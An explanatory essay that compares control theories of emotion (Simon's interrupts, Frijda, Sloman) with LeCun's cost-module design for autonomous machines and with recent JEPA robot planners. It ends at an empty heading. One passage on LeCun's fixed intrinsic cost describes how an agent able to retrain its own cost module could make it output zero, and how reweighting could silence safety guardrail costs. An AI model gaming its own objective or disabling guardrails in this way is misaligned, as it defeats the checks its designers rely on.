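# Emotions as interrupts and reconfigurers, compared with costs that only evaluate

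## What is the difference between evaluating a situation and being moved by it?

Control theories of emotion explain emotions such as fear and anger by their effects on how a mind runs. On these theories, an emotion interrupts what a person is doing, turns their attention elsewhere and changes which aims come first. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, set out an early version in 1967, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman and the psychologist Nico Frijda later built fuller ones. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design for autonomous machines in which one part rates how good or bad a situation is, and he inferred that such machines would have the equivalent of emotions. Rating a situation seems different from interrupting what a mind is doing, which raises the question of whether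 a rating can produce an interruption.

### A fire in the kitchen

Suppose a man is carrying a full bowl of soup from the stove to the table. He watches the rim, takes short steps and thinks about where to put the bowl down. Then, out of the corner of his eye, he sees a pan of oil catch fire.

He judges that the fire is bad, much worse than cold soup or a stained carpet. He also stops walking and looks at the pan. He forgets the soup, which he may leave on the nearest shelf and later have trouble finding, and he doesn't answer the telephone if it rings. The pan's lid, which he would have ignored a moment earlier, now stands out. His heart speeds up, his muscles tense, and his hand is ready to reach for the lid before he has thought much about it.

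A person can make the same judgement without any of this happening. An insurance clerk who reads about the same fire a month later can agree completely with the man about how bad it was and go on drinking her coffee. The fire doesn't threaten her, but philosophers have closer cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) reports a standard objection to the theory that emotions are judgements, which is that a person can judge that someone has wronged him and have no motivation to do anything about it. People can also feel an emotion that contradicts their judgement, as when a passenger judges that flying is not dangerous and is still afraid.

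These examples come from ordinary life, not experiments. In the second, the frightened passenger might still rate the flight as dangerous at some level that never reaches his considered opinion. The examples therefore show that emotion is distinct from considered judgement, but not whether it can occur without any cruder kind of rating.

An *evaluation* is a rating, crude or considered, of a state, event or plan as better or worse, apart from anything the rating causes. In people, evaluations nearly always have effects, but something other than another rating has to connect the man's "this is bad" with his feet, eyes and hands. The clerk can have the same rating without that connection being active.

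### Goals, costs and interrupts

A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent (a person, an animal or a machine that acts) works to bring about, such as soup on the table. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to achieve the goal. LeCun describes planning in much this way in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. In his account, a machine has a target state and a world model, which predicts what state will result from a given action, and the machine searches for a sequence of actions that ends at the target.

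A *cost* is a number that evaluates something, where lower is better. If an agent is carrying soup to a table, a plan that spills the soup has a higher cost than one that doesn't, and an agent that can compare the two costs has a reason to walk slowly.

*Attention* is the selection of some of the available information for further work at the expense of the rest. The man cannot study the rim of the bowl and the stove equally well at once. *Priority* is a goal's place in the queue for attention and action, which is easily confused with its importance. He presumably cares more about his daughter's health than about the soup, but the soup sensibly has priority for these ten seconds because he doesn't need to do anything about her health on the way to the table.

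An *interrupt* is a signal that suspends a running activity to make room for something more urgent. The word comes from computing, where a keyboard or disk can signal the processor to break off the program it is running. *Reconfiguration* is a coordinated change across many parts of an agent, such as its perception, memory, goals and readiness to act. A doorbell might interrupt the man without reconfiguring him much. He puts the bowl down, opens the door, signs for a parcel and comes back to the soup. The fire interrupts him and also changes what he notices, what comes to mind and what his body is ready to do, all to the same end.

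### What counts as an emotion

The history of the word "emotion" favours the view that emotion involves being moved, not just evaluating. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion*, the general term became prominent only in the nineteenth century, long after words like "fear" and "shame", as a metaphor drawn from agitated motion or turbulence. The entry adds that the metaphor covers quiet states, such as being pleased or sad about something, only because it is vague. This is a reason for some caution, because control theorists favour examples like fires and bears, and a theory that fits those may fit sadness badly.

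The category of emotion also includes both events, such as panic, and standing dispositions, such as hostility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people treat fear as a better example of an emotion than awe, and disagree about whether boredom is one at all. In *Foundations of Emotion* (2025), the philosopher Christine Tappolet distinguishes being afraid of dogs in general, which a person can be while asleep, from being afraid now because a dog is near. Theorists mostly use "emotion" to mean the second kind, an episode, which is also the kind in the kitchen fire example.

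Three neighbours of emotion need separating from it, and theorists dispute the border with each.

*Moods* seem to lack an object. The man fears the fire, but if he is irritable for the rest of the evening, he may not be irritable about anything in particular. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* therefore treated moods as a separate class of states that make certain emotions more likely but are not emotions themselves. The current version leaves open whether they are a separate class, and cites the philosopher Peter Goldie for the view that a mood's object is the whole world.

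*Affect* is the broadest of these words. It covers emotions, moods and any other state that feels pleasant or unpleasant. The psychologist James Russell uses "core affect" for a simple background feeling that blends pleasure or displeasure with a degree of arousal. On his view people are always in some state of core affect, so the man was already in one while he was carrying the soup, before there was any fire to be afraid of.

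The third border, with *bodily states* such as pain and hunger, matters most for LeCun's claim. One way to draw it is to ask whether a person can give reasons that justify the state. If the man is angry at whoever left the pan on the heat, he can defend his anger by pointing to what that person did, but nobody defends a pain in the lower back this way. Another way is to look at what sets the state off. Andrea Scarantino, a philosopher of emotion, observes in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science* that drives such as hunger seem to start mostly from inside the body, while emotions such as fear seem to start mostly from outside it.

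The psychologist Dalbir Bindra thought the distinction was a mistake. He argued in 1969 that hunger and fear work alike, since each makes an animal attend selectively to certain things (food, or a way out) and readies it for a certain class of actions. Another psychologist, Silvan Tomkins, had earlier taken nearly the opposite view, that hunger only signals a need for food and the animal acts on that need only when it feels an emotion, distress. Scarantino thinks that no argument can settle in advance whether to group hunger with emotions such as fear, and that the choice depends on what a theory gains by it and how much weight the theorist gives to common sense.

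LeCun groups pain, pleasure and hunger together as "instantaneous emotions". A reader who doesn't consider hunger an emotion will find this part of his claim too easy to satisfy, since a machine that registers a low battery as a cost would already have the equivalent of an emotion. That objection doesn't apply to the rest of his claim, which covers fear and elation, because he traces these to the anticipation of bad and good outcomes.

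### Three families of theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a typical episode of fear with a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The episode has six parts: an appraisal of the bear as dangerous, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a characteristic facial expression, a tendency to flee, and a narrowing of attention. We could list the same parts for the man in the kitchen. Theories of emotion differ over which parts are essential, and most fall into three families.

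Feeling theories identify an emotion with a conscious experience, so the man's fear is how the moment feels to him. For William James, it is the feeling of his own pounding heart and tensing muscles. Evaluative theories say that an emotion is, or at least must include, an evaluation of the circumstances, such as the man's judgment that the fire is dangerous. Motivational theories identify an emotion with whatever readies and drives a person to act, so the man's fear is mainly an impulse to get away from the danger.

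Scarantino, who did much to establish this division, is a motivational theorist. Tappolet uses the same three headings, although she thinks that emotions resemble perceptions of value and so belongs to the evaluative camp. Her use of them is some reason to think that the division isn't biased towards motivational theories.

The control theories go in the third family, where Scarantino puts both Simon and Frijda. Simon contrasted emotion with motivation, but Scarantino reads him as distinguishing motivation driven by urgency from other kinds of motivation. Frijda fits more easily, because he held that an emotion is a readiness to act that "clamors for attention and execution". Scarantino's tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants is a readiness to act, but it does not clamour, so it is not an emotion on Frijda's account. Sloman belongs with them because he also locates emotion in what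 happens to the control of thought and action.

Some motivational theories are not control theories. In Tomkins's account, distress makes an animal eat because distress is unpleasant and eating relieves it. This explanation doesn't require the animal to have been interrupted. Control theorists are also not the only ones who discuss attention. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa describes emotions as mechanisms that control salience, meaning what stands out to a person among everything they could notice or think about. His view is very close to a control theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it among theories that combine evaluation with feeling.

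The families also share more than their definitions suggest. A control theorist can accept that the man evaluates the fire. Something in him has to register that the fire is more urgent than the soup, or he would have no reason to leave the soup. Many psychologists likewise hold that an appraisal causes an emotion and that a tendency to act is part of the emotion. Control theorists differ from those with a purely evaluative view because they treat the rating as only the first step.

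### Where LeCun and the control theorists part

LeCun's design has a cost module, which reduces the agent's situation to a single number, and an actor, which looks for actions that will keep that number low. From this he concludes that such agents "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Control theorists would ask how the number affects the rest of the agent.

LeCun's premise is that the cost drives behaviour, because the machine picks its actions by their cost. A cost can therefore make one way of carrying soup win over another. The disagreement is over whether it can also make an agent that is busy comparing ways of carrying soup stop, look at the stove, and get its eyes, memory and limbs ready for a different job. That is much less clear. LeCun's machine also has a configurator, a module that adjusts the other modules to the task at hand. *Introduction to Latent Variable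 Energy-Based Models* (2023), which summarises the design, says that the configurator switches the machine between tasks. So the machine may have what control theorists ask for, but in a different module from the one LeCun points to when he speaks of emotions.

All of this concerns *function*, meaning what triggers a state and what the state then changes in the agent. Whether there is anything it is like to be in that state is a separate question, about *feeling*. LeCun's vocabulary can blur the two. He speaks of the agent's "discomfort", but he puts the word in quotation marks and defines it as a quantity. When he says a robot feels "good" when it stands up, he means that its cost is low at that moment, and his argument does not require the robot to enjoy standing.

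Motivational theorists disagree about whether an emotion must be felt. The philosophers Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni hold that an emotion is a *felt* readiness to act. Scarantino holds that it is a cause of such readiness, which the person may or may not feel. He considers this an advantage because scientists can then study fear in a rat without first proving that the rat has experiences. Other researchers, including the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, define emotions as feelings.

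The question is still open for machines. Tappolet lists among the field's new questions whether artificial systems could have emotions even if they could not experience anything. In *Can machines have emotions?* (2024), the philosopher Anand Vaidya rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they lack the capacity for feelings, though he does not claim to have shown decisively that they can have them. Anyone who sides with Barrett and LeDoux will say that a study of function is about something other than emotion. But function can be studied from a diagram of the machine, by tracing which signals reach which modules and finding out whether the fire would interrupt a robot with a bowl of soup.

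## How does a cost module choose what an agent does?

LeCun posted his design online in June 2022 as a position paper. He says that others had already thought of almost all the ideas in it, and that his proposal is a way to combine them. He aims for a machine whose behaviour comes from internal objectives rather than from hard-wired programs or external rewards.

Besides the world model, cost module, actor and configurator, the machine has a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world from sensor signals, and a short-term memory, which stores states together with their costs.

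LeCun wants all six modules to be *differentiable*, meaning a computer can work out how much a small change in one module's output would raise or lower the cost. The machine can then use the cost to improve a plan or to train its modules.

### What goes into the cost

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which rates how bad the state is in itself. TC is the *critic*, or trainable cost, which mainly predicts how high the intrinsic cost will be later. Each part is a weighted sum of smaller costs:

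IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each of the smaller costs gives the agent one drive. For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic costs that rise with excessive force on its body, dangerous heat or a low battery. Others would fall when the robot stands up, meets something new or is around people. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which determine how much each drive counts. Suppose the battery cost is 3 with a weight of 2, and the force cost is 4 with a weight of 1. Their weighted total is 6 + 4 = 10. A force cost of 10 and a full battery would give the same total, so you can't tell from the total alone what is wrong.

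Learning can change the critic but not the intrinsic cost. LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" and a drift towards bad behaviour. A collapse could happen if an agent that works to keep a number low could also retrain the module that computes it. The easiest solution would be to make the module output zero in every situation, including dangerous ones.

This protection is incomplete because the configurator can change the weights u. It cannot change what the heat cost measures, but it could remove that cost's influence by setting its weight to zero. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including any costs that serve as safety guardrails, hard to control.

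The critic learns from the agent's own history. The memory stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the machine retrieves the state at some past time τ and the intrinsic cost a little later, at τ + δ. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

‖IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ)‖²

Suppose a robot's hand approached a hot pan, and two seconds later the heat cost was 10. Training pushes the critic's output for "hand approaching a hot pan" towards 10, before any burn has happened. If only one approach in five ends in a burn and the heat cost is otherwise 0, the error is smallest when the critic predicts the average, 2. A one-in-five chance of a burn therefore gets a much lower predicted cost than a certain burn. LeCun presents this as the simplest scheme and mentions others that would predict a whole distribution of future costs.

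The critic also lets the configurator focus the agent on a subgoal, such as carrying soup to a table. A trained sub-cost would then measure how far the agent still is from getting the soup there. So the critic can contain measures of progress on a task as well as predictions of harm.

### Planning with the cost

LeCun calls planning *Mode-2*, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", which is slow and deliberate thinking. A planning episode has seven steps:

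1. Perception estimates the current state, and the cost module computes and stores its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that these actions would lead to.
4. The cost module rates each predicted state, and the ratings add up to a total for the plan, C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where T is the number of steps that the agent looks ahead.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total. It may have to go through steps 2 to 5 many times.
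6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors. The agent then starts again from a new observation.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic can later learn from.

In the fifth step, the cost affects what the agent does. If the cost changes smoothly as the actions change, the agent can calculate which small adjustment to each action in the plan would lower the total. A robot carrying soup, for example, might tilt the bowl a little less. If the cost jumps abruptly, or if the agent has only a few distinct actions to choose from, the actor needs another method, such as searching through a tree of alternatives. With either method, the actor searches for a better plan using the cost module's ratings.

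Engineers have used this kind of loop, called *model-predictive control*, for decades. LeCun notes that in his version, unlike the classical one, the machine learns its world model and its cost function. (He must mean the critic, since the intrinsic cost is fixed.) If the outcome of a plan is uncertain, the world model can predict several possible outcomes, and the actor can minimise the average cost alone or also penalise plans whose costs vary widely.

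Now suppose that a robot is standing near the stove with a bowl of soup, and that it plans three steps ahead. The only task cost measures how far the soup is from the table, and it has a weight of 1. There is no danger, so the intrinsic cost is zero in every predicted state. The actor compares two plans:

| Plan | Cost after step 1 | Cost after step 2 | Cost after step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
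| Go on to the table | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Turn back to the stove | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The robot goes on because the total cost of doing so is 3, compared with 9 for turning back. It takes only the first step of its plan, then observes the kitchen again and makes a new plan. The costs of going on are now 1, 0 and 0, while turning back still has a total cost of 9, so the robot takes another step towards the table.

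If someone pushes a chair into an agent's path, the world model can predict a collision and the actor can look for a way round, even though nobody wrote a rule about chairs. LeCun argues for giving machines objectives largely because a designer who programs behaviour directly has to foresee the conditions in which the machine will act, and the behaviour may fail when those conditions change.

The choice depends only on how the plans' total costs compare. If every cost were ten times as large, the totals would be 30 and 90 and the robot would still go on. It would also go on if a low battery added 50 to both totals, making them 53 and 59, because a cost that is the same under every plan doesn't affect which plan the robot chooses, however large it is. The low battery can change what the robot does only if the actor proposes a plan that would address it, such as going to the charger.

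### Acting without planning

The agent can also act in *Mode-1*, which LeCun compares to Kahneman's fast "System 1". In this mode a part of the actor, the *policy*, goes directly from the current state to an action:

a[0] = A(s[0])

The cost module still computes the cost of the current state, and the memory stores it, but the action doesn't depend on that cost. LeCun says this process uses neither the world model nor the cost.

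A robot that has carried soup hundreds of times might do it in Mode-1. If a pan catches fire, the cost of the current state might jump from 0 to 40, and the memory would record that value. The robot might still respond well, because its policy receives input from perception and its training may have included fires. But the sight of the fire would have caused that response, and the robot would have done the same with the cost module disconnected.

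The cost influences Mode-1 during training. The agent first uses Mode-2 to plan a good sequence of actions, then adjusts its policy until the policy's actions come close to the planned ones. After that, it can perform the skill without planning. LeCun likens this to compiling a program. The costs have shaped the skill, but they don't need to be active when the agent uses it.

Mode-1 also takes much less computation than Mode-2. It needs only a single pass through a policy, and an agent can run several policies at once, each for its own set of tasks. Mode-2 needs the world model, and LeCun gives the agent only one world-model "engine". The configurator can set up this engine for different tasks, but only one at a time, so the agent can't focus on two complex tasks at once. LeCun believes people have the same limit.

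He wants a single engine because it saves hardware and lets the agent apply what it learns in one task to another. For example, a robot that has learned how soup moves in a bowl can use some of that to carry a bucket. He suggests that people also have a single engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, which might explain why a person can do only one conscious reasoning task at a time.

The drawback of this arrangement is that other matters have to wait. While the engine is predicting routes to the table, it isn't predicting what a pan of hot oil will do in the next minute. If the actor hasn't proposed a plan for dealing with the oil, that plan has no total cost to compare with the others, so the agent can't choose it.

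### LeCun's claim about emotions

Near the end of the paper, LeCun compares the modules with parts of the mammalian brain, a comparison he calls "somewhat speculative". He suggests that pain, pleasure and hunger may come from brain structures, such as the amygdala, that play a role like that of the intrinsic cost. Fear and elation may come from structures that anticipate outcomes as the critic does.

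LeCun concludes that machines will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions" because a cost module drives their behaviour "by searching for optimal actions". He says these emotions will come from the intrinsic cost or from the critic's anticipation of outcomes.

LeCun hedges his claims about brains with "may" but calls machine emotions inevitable. "Inevitable" makes sense if "the equivalent of emotions" means only a state that one of these two modules produces, since any machine built to his plan would then have emotions. But if the term also implies that the state interrupts the agent or changes its priorities, LeCun would need a further argument, because a machine could have both modules without having such a state.

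LeCun's reasoning also contains a slip. In his own description of the design, the actor, not the cost module, searches for optimal actions, and it does so only in Mode-2. In Mode-1 a high cost has no effect on the current action, so it is hard to call the cost an emotion on the grounds that it drives behaviour. LeCun could answer that costs drove the planning that produced the habit, but then the emotion's influence would lie in the past.

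LeCun's two sources of emotion also overlap. Earlier in the paper, he lists "instinctive fears" alongside pain and hunger as intrinsic costs, and says the intrinsic cost rises when the agent is close to fire or extreme heat. A kitchen fire could therefore raise the intrinsic cost immediately, without a prediction from the critic. The intrinsic cost can also rate predicted states. A robot that simulates putting its hand in the flame would get a high intrinsic cost for a burn that hasn't happened. This looks like anticipation, and so like fear, but it doesn't involve the critic. The problem is more with the labels than with the design, which could work equally well whichever module LeCun assigned fear to.

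LeCun has since repeated the claim in somewhat different words. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported his view that future AI systems will need emotions to set goals and understand consequences, and that emotions are an "inseparable component of their design".

LeCun debated Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (December 2025). According to The Decoder, he defined emotions there as the "anticipation of outcomes". On this view, a system has something that functions like an emotion if it has a world model and can predict whether an action will help or hinder a goal. The definition fits fear and elation, but pain and hunger, which he counted as emotions in 2022, don't have to involve anticipation. The definition is also easier for a machine to meet in one respect, since it doesn't require built-in drives.

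In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* (2026), an interview for the Financial Times, Heikkilä explains that LeCun's new architecture relies on "emotions", meaning past experiences and evaluations that guide its predictions. In LeCun's example, if he pinches her, she feels pain and her mental model of him changes. The next time he moves his arm towards hers, she will recoil because she predicts another pinch, and the emotion this prediction evokes is "fear or avoidance of pain".

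Most of this is easy to describe in terms of the 2022 design. The pinch raises the intrinsic cost, the memory stores that cost, and the critic learns to predict pain when the arm approaches. One pinch might be enough, because LeCun thinks a suitable memory could learn from a single case.

The source of the recoil is harder to identify. A Mode-2 search could find that pulling away is the lowest-cost plan, but people recoil faster than they plan. A Mode-1 policy could already produce the movement, but then the critic's prediction wouldn't trigger it. LeCun's phrase "fear or avoidance" is similar to the view of motivational theorists, who would say that the impulse to pull away is the core of the fear. He doesn't explain in his example how the prediction produces that impulse.

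### What current planners minimise

LeCun told Heikkilä that "baby" versions of his architecture would appear within a year. Researchers have already built planners on some of his ideas, but with much simpler costs than the one he described in 2022. These planners use a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which is LeCun's approach to world models. A JEPA converts camera images into *representations*, sets of numbers that keep the more predictable features of a scene, and predicts the next representation instead of every pixel of the next image.

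Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduced, plans for a robot arm in this way. The researchers give it a picture of the result they want, such as the gripper in a certain place. The planner then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here, s is the current position of the gripper, z is the representation of what the camera sees now, and z_goal is the representation of the picture. P is the world model's prediction of the representation after T actions. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean that the planner adds up the absolute differences between the prediction and the goal across all features, so the cost is a distance from the goal.

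The planner samples many random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples new ones near them, and repeats this several times. The arm performs the first action, the camera takes another picture, and planning starts again. This is recognisably LeCun's Mode-2 loop. The researchers trained the world model on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, without reward or success labels. In three reaching tests in laboratories absent from the training data, the planner brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target.

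According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), recent JEPA planners minimise a distance between predicted and goal representations, and their performance is promising but still limited. V-JEPA 2-AC uses the distance only at the last predicted state, while the planner in *UniJEPA* (2026) adds up the squared distance from the goal at every step, which is closer to LeCun's original sum.

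In the soup example, suppose the robot could also linger by the stove and then hurry, with task costs of 3, 2 and 0. These add up to 5, so a planner that sums the costs of every step chooses to go straight to the table, which has a total cost of 3. A planner that counts only the last state gives both plans a cost of 0, so it ranks them equally. It would also rank a plan that moves the gripper through a flame as highly as one that goes around it, provided the scene looks the same at the end.

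In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept the last-state distance as the cost but made the world model much larger. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and tested planning in more than 50,000 episodes. On a real robot arm, success at grasping, lifting and moving objects tended to rise with model size. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. Since the larger models predicted better but their predictions were rated with the same formula, a machine can evidently become much more competent without a richer cost.

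A distance between representations can also be a poor measure of progress. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a success rate of 86.1% on robot-arm tasks for a planner whose representations are organised around objects, compared with 35.2% for one based on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. Bad predictions were only part of the reason, because the distance matched the arm's physical distance from the goal less closely in the weaker systems even when the researchers computed it from real camera images instead of predictions.

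Such trouble likely arises because learning to predict doesn't by itself encourage a model to keep the information a robot needs for control, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*. They added two training objectives, one of which, *inverse dynamics*, has the model work out which action led from one state to the next. Their planner then succeeded in 98% of trials on a standard pushing task and 87% on a task with cubes. Better representations help because the cost can depend only on what the representation contains. If a robot's representation left out the flame, its cost module would rate a burning kitchen the same as one that wasn't on fire.

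The costs in V-JEPA 2-AC, UniJEPA and RoboJEPA have no built-in drives, such as terms for heat, force or a low battery, and no critic that predicts them. These planners therefore lack both sources of machine emotion in LeCun's 2022 account. Under his 2025 definition, however, they seem to have the equivalent of emotions already, since each has a world model and predicts whether an action will bring it closer to a goal. Many readers will find this definition too generous, because it would also cover a robot arm working out how to pick up a cup.

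These planners also don't choose their own goals. When V-JEPA 2-AC had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, the researchers supplied three pictures as goals. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for the last 4. This schedule was fixed, so the planner would have moved on to the second picture even if the gripper had failed to grasp the object. A high cost could change how the arm moved towards the current picture, but not when the planner switched to the next one.

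## Why would an agent with several needs have to be interruptible?

A fixed schedule, like the one that moves V-JEPA 2-AC from one goal picture to the next, is good enough as long as nothing more urgent comes up. Simon (1967) argued in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* that more urgent things do come up for people, and that they need a mechanism for interrupting what they are doing. He thought this mechanism has the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion.

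Simon was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1963 that programs meant to simulate human thinking had no emotions, and that people nearly always serve several motives at once while programs do not. Simon conceded that this was true of most existing programs. He wanted to show that a theory of the mind as an information processor could account for both emotion and multiple motives without changing its basic design.

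### Simon's premises

Simon doesn't number his premises, but his argument needs four:

1. The agent's central processor does only a few things at a time.
2. The agent has several needs.
3. Its environment changes in ways that it can't predict.
4. It has to meet some of its needs by a certain time.

Simon calls a processor *serial* if it does only a few things at a time. He admits that the word means little unless we specify what counts as one thing and how long a moment lasts, since any serial system can do many things given enough time. He chooses a tenth of a second, roughly the time the simplest reflex takes, and the "chunk", a single familiar item such as a digit or a short word. He then claims that mental activity during a tenth of a second affects only a few chunks, perhaps seven.

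His main evidence is that people can attend to very little at once. He also argues from engineering that if two parts of a system work at the same time and each depends on what the other is doing, something has to coordinate them, and that coordinator will itself work serially. Most human behaviour uses much of the body, so it needs a lot of coordination, which people notice when they try to pat their head while rubbing their stomach.

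A serial processor can run a hierarchy of programs. In Simon's example, the program for walking to the 1400 block repeats two smaller programs, walking one block and crossing one intersection, until the walker arrives. Walking one block in turn consists of left and right steps. Everything the walker does serves the program at the top, so he is very single-minded, and nothing in his instructions would make him move out of the way of a car.

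### What an agent can manage without emotion

Having several needs doesn't by itself call for emotion, in Simon's view, because a serial processor has ordinary ways to cope with them.

An agent can stop working on a goal because it has reached it or because it has come close enough, which Simon calls *satisficing*. A chess program satisfices if it stops searching once it finds a move that wins at least a pawn. Simon also lists two other stopping rules, using emotion words only as labels. "Impatience" means stopping when the time is up and perhaps taking the best option so far, and "discouragement" means stopping after a certain set of methods has failed.

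The processor can also put its goals in a queue. If an animal gets thirsty while it is building a nest, drinking waits until the nest-building program ends. According to Simon, this works only if meeting the animal's needs takes a small part of its time on average, and if the animal feels each need well before its survival is at risk. Hunger, for example, has to start early enough to leave time for finding food. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, a fixed timetable can replace the queue.

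Finally, a single goal can include many criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants to dine on legally obtained, cooked roast beef, using a knife and fork and wearing a dinner jacket. Simon sees no need to single out one criterion as "the goal" and treat the others as side conditions. Chess programs of the time already chose moves this way, based on the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move.

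An agent that judges options by several criteria is evaluating them, and LeCun's weighted sum of costs is a more elaborate way of doing this. Simon treats such judging as part of motivation, his term for whatever controls attention at a given time, and says it requires no special mechanism for emotion. So an agent could rate its options by every need it has and still lack what Simon means by emotion.

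### A deadline that the queue misses

Suppose a robot starts washing up at noon, a job that takes 30 minutes. Just after it starts, a pan of oil on the hob begins to overheat, and someone has to move the pan within 10 minutes. The robot adds this goal to its queue, finishes the washing-up at 12:30, and turns to the pan 20 minutes too late.

Suppose a robot is washing plates when a pan catches fire, and it won't start its next task until 12:30. It could rate the fire as a thousand times worse than dirty plates and move the pan to the front of its queue, but it would still keep washing until 12:30. To save the kitchen, the robot also needs a mechanism that can interrupt the washing.

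Simon therefore sets two requirements. The agent needs a *noticing process* that checks, continuously or almost continuously, for reasons to interrupt the current program. This process must also be able to set the program aside, whether the agent returns to it later or abandons it. A robot that met only the first requirement would notice the smoking oil but keep scrubbing.

The noticing process doesn't need a processor of its own. Simon allows for a single serial processor that switches back and forth quickly between the task and the check, though it then has to check often enough. If the robot checks every *c* minutes and takes *r* minutes to deal with the problem, it can be sure of meeting a deadline of *d* minutes only if

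c + r ≤ d

If moving the pan takes 4 minutes and the deadline is 10, the robot has to check the hob at least every 6 minutes. A robot that checks only between tasks may go 30 minutes without looking.

Needs that build up inside the body call for a slightly different arrangement. Simon proposes that each drive has a level, which rises with the hours since the animal last satisfied it, and a threshold at which the drive becomes urgent and interrupts. A need for something the body can store only in small amounts will generally rise faster. Suppose that both thresholds are 8, that thirst rises by 2 an hour and that hunger rises by 1 an hour:

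| Hours since the start | Thirst | Hunger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | The animal carries on with its task |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | Thirst interrupts; the animal drinks, and thirst returns to 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | The animal carries on with its task |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Thirst and hunger both interrupt |

At 8 hours the animal needs a further rule, because the thresholds don't determine whether it should eat or drink first. The thresholds also have to suit the surroundings. If the animal would collapse at a thirst of 12, a threshold of 8 gives it two hours to find water, which is too little if the nearest water is three hours away.

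The level of a drive is a rating, much like one of LeCun's intrinsic costs. The threshold adds a rule for what happens when the rating gets high enough, whatever the animal is doing. The soup example had a cost for a low battery but no such rule.

Simon divides the needs that interrupt people into three classes. Some come from uncertain events in the environment, such as a loud noise that signals danger. People are more likely to notice these events if they are intense and unexpected. Others are physiological and usually signal that the body is running out of something. The rest come from memory, as when one thought leads to another that makes a person anxious.

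### From interrupts to emotions

Simon connects his design argument to emotion by describing how people and animals respond to a sudden, intense stimulus. The stimulus disrupts the brain's electrical activity, which he interprets as one set of goals being interrupted and replaced by another. It often arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, and he says people generally use the word "emotion" for this arousal. People also commonly report feelings in response.

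Simon thinks the brain's interruption comes first and causes the arousal. He cites evidence that animals still show normal emotional behaviour after many of the connections between the brain and the autonomic system are destroyed. He assumes that feelings come last, from the person sensing the arousal in his own body, but his theory is about how goals get interrupted, and he says he will largely ignore the rest.

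On this account, emotion is mostly useful. An interruption can set off a long, well-organised response, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft. Emotion becomes disruptive when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because the stimulus then interrupts the response as well. For example, if a kitchen alarm startles a man again each time he reaches for the lid of a pan, he may never get the lid on.

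The theory also explains how practice reduces interruption. A novice cyclist trying to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice he interrupts himself less and shows less emotion. Simon explains that he now has a program for talking while keeping his balance. Balance used to interrupt the conversation and is now one of the criteria his actions have to meet. Practice can turn an interrupt into part of an ordinary evaluation, at least for dangers that are familiar enough. It also improves responses to interruption, so that they no longer overcorrect and cause a new interruption.

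Simon concludes that emotion is associated mainly with urgent needs that arise unexpectedly and in unfamiliar circumstances. Learning can also fail. Someone who doesn't respond in time and gets hurt may respond more hastily and less effectively the next time.

The prediction about practice fits everyday experience, but the view that emotions are evaluations could also explain why the skilled cyclist is calmer: he no longer judges the road to be so dangerous. Simon makes a more distinctive prediction about a hungry rat in a maze. The rat can learn where it will get a shock, even though this has nothing to do with finding food, because the shock interrupts its search. Simon expects a hungrier rat to be harder to interrupt and so to learn less about the shocks.

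Simon also uses the theory to explain why dealing with people is so emotional. Other people are the most active and important part of a person's environment, and responding to them in real time often means interrupting something else. As people grow up, they learn to notice more signals that call for an interruption, such as a friend's change of expression, which should make social life more emotional. But they also learn to predict others and respond to them well, which should make it less so. An experienced salesman, for example, finds customers less stressful than he once did. Simon admits that the theory can't predict which effect will be larger. He relies instead on the common observation that social life becomes more emotional through adolescence and then gradually less so, which is consistent with the theory.

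In a footnote, Simon says that his theory probably doesn't explain intense aesthetic emotion, because music can arouse the autonomic system without interrupting anything. He adds that "emotion" covers varied phenomena, which may involve different mechanisms.

### A version for modern AI

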